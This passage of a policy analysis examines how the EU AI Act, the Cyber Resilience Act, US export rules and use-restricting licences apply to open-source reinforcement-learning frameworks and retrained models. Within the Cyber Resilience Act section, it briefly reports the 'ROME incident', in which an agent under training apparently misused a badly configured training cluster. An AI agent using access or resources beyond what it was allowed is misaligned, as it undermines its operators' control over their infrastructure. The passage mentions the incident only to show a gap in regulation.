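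The agreement covers tools "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, but a framework is used before the system exists, so it arguably falls outside the duty even without the exemption. Recital 103 denies the Act's open-source exceptions to components that a supplier monetises, including through paid support or a related platform. Prime Intellect gives away prime-rl and sells the computing power to run it, and regulators or courts would have to decide whether this counts as monetising the framework. A paid training service has a weaker claim to the exemption, because its customers get access to a service rather than to code under a free licence.

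### When retraining makes someone a provider

People who use a framework to change a model can take on legal duties. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If a start-up turned a general office agent into one that ranks job applicants, the start-up would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The amended article requires the original provider to help, for example by explaining known failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

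The Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, but most retraining will not trigger them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the Commission limits the duties to the modification.

Reinforcement learning usually stays far below this threshold. Xiaomi pretrained the larger MiMo model on 30 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning used at most 111 billion tokens, or 0.37% as many, over the 30 steps in its timeline. Updating the weights made up 43.5% of the cost of reinforcement learning. If computation was proportional to cost, the whole stage, including generation and grading, took about 0.9% as much computation as pretraining. An outside team could then repeat it 38 times and use less than a third of the pretraining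 computation.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that the Commission's guidelines identify general-purpose models by the computation used to train them, and the guidelines also judge modifications by computation. If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale danger from the most capable models. Prime Intellect's two-day run could have performed at most about 8 × 10²¹ operations, a quarter of the lower threshold, even if all 48 processors had worked at their theoretical maximum throughout. A run of MiMo's size would need about 2.8 × 10²² operations for the weight updates alone, and generating the attempts would probably take it over the lower threshold. So the same run could trigger duties or not, depending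 on whether the original developer disclosed its training compute.

Open-source models get a partial exemption too. Their providers can skip some of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, according to the copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to inno3's *Open Source and AI*. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that these exemptions are limited.

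The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Pretraining the larger MiMo model took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token, so capable open models can fall just below the threshold. ROME was much smaller, so the reporting duty would almost certainly not have applied to Alibaba even if it had released the model in Europe.

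### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is the European law most likely to affect framework maintainers. It sets security rules for software and connected devices. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who supply a product commercially. It also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer.

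Article 24 gives stewards three kinds of duty:

- They must write down and follow a security policy that covers how developers handle flaws.
- They must cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request.
- They must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in development, and severe incidents on the systems they provide for it.

An early warning about an exploited flaw is due within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Unlike manufacturers, stewards do not face administrative fines.

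Under the Act as adopted, the reporting article applies from 11 September 2026 and most other provisions from 11 December 2027. Article 24, which extends reporting to stewards, is not among the early provisions, so on a plain reading manufacturers have had to report since September 2026 and stewards will have to from December 2027.

The Linux Foundation looks like a steward for OpenEnv, which its Agentic AI Foundation hosts, and Hugging Face may be one for TRL. verl's steward is harder to identify because a steward must be a legal person, and a project's shared GitHub account is not one. ByteDance or another supporting company might qualify. Individual volunteers who contribute code are not stewards. A hub does not place a package on the market just by hosting it, but Prime Intellect could count as a manufacturer for its own commercial tools.

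Companies that build on a framework have duties that could help its maintainers. A manufacturer must check the open-source components it uses and report any flaw it finds to whoever maintains them. It must also share any fix it has written. Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

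The Cyber Resilience Act would not have covered the ROME incident. An agent's misuse of a badly configured training cluster may not reveal a flaw in any product, and the cluster was not a system that a steward provides for developing software. Agent incidents during private training therefore fall mostly outside both European laws, so a voluntary template would be useful.

### United States rules

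American export rules can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to share it with foreign nationals. However, the Export Administration Regulations exclude published software, defined as software available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. A framework on GitHub under the Apache licence fits this definition. Publishers of some encryption code must first notify the government, but training frameworks normally rely on standard encryption from other packages.

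A hub that shares biology tasks only with approved researchers has not published them in the sense the exclusion requires, so the export rules may apply to those tasks. Most software still needs no licence for most destinations, but the hub would have to check. The rules may also apply when a company gives one partner an unreleased version of a framework. Private technical help can need a licence even when the code is public.

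The same exclusion should also cover published model weights, though it does not cover weights that a company keeps private. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government can therefore act quickly against a closed model, but it would have much less power over weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

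An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order concerns models, so it does not cover training frameworks. It is less clear how it applies when a company plans to publish the weights of a top model, or when an outside team retrains one. Developers cannot easily find out, because in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

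| Rule | Open-source framework | Model | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Exempt under a free licence | General-purpose models not exempt | Frameworks whose owners sell related services |
| AI Act, general-purpose model duties | Do not apply | Apply, with a partial exemption for open models | Large retraining runs when the original compute is unknown |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Steward duties for some organisations | Can apply to software products that contain a model | Who counts as the steward of a shared project |
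| US export rules | Published code excluded | Published weights probably excluded; closed models can be controlled | Material shared only with approved users |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Does not apply | Covers top models before release | Open-weight releases and retrained models |

### Licences that restrict use

Some developers try to limit misuse through the licence. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). BigScience released its open language model BLOOM under one in 2022. That licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions. A framework could adopt similar terms, such as a ban on training agents to attack computers without permission.

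Such a licence publicly states what the developers consider unacceptable and gives them grounds to ask a hub to remove a harmful model. Companies with legal departments will usually comply with it. But the licence mostly affects people who were unlikely to cause serious harm anyway.

Licence terms are much harder to enforce for a framework than for a model. A published model may be recognisable from its weights or answers, but a trained model usually shows no sign of whether its developer used slime, verl or private code. A maintainer would have to discover the breach, identify who was responsible and bring a case, possibly in another country. It is also doubtful that a copyright licence on a training program can control the weights the program produces.

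Licence terms that restrict use also conflict with the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition rules out licences that discriminate against people, groups or fields of use, so a licence that bans weapons research doesn't qualify, however sensible the ban may be. If TRL adopted such a ban, projects that build on it, such as Axolotl and Unsloth, would have to pass the restriction on to their users or stop using new versions.

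In Europe, maintainers who add a restriction could also lose their legal exemption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the Act's open-source exemption for models. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a licence does not qualify under the guidelines if it lacks any of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute. The guidelines are about models, but Article 25(4) uses the same phrase, "free and open-source licence", for tools. A maintainer who banned certain uses might therefore have to negotiate written agreements with companies that build high-risk systems. Orrick warns that even extra terms about who becomes the legal provider of a modified model could endanger the exemption.

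Changing a framework's licence would achieve little, because copies already released under Apache 2.0 keep the old terms. Maintainers would also need to check that they have the right to relicense code from outside contributors.

Restrictions make more sense where someone can enforce them, as with hosted training services and privately shared biology tasks. For general training code, maintainers would do better to keep a standard open-source licence and state separately which uses they will not support. They could then refuse to help with those uses or to merge code written for them, and the licence would still qualify as open source.
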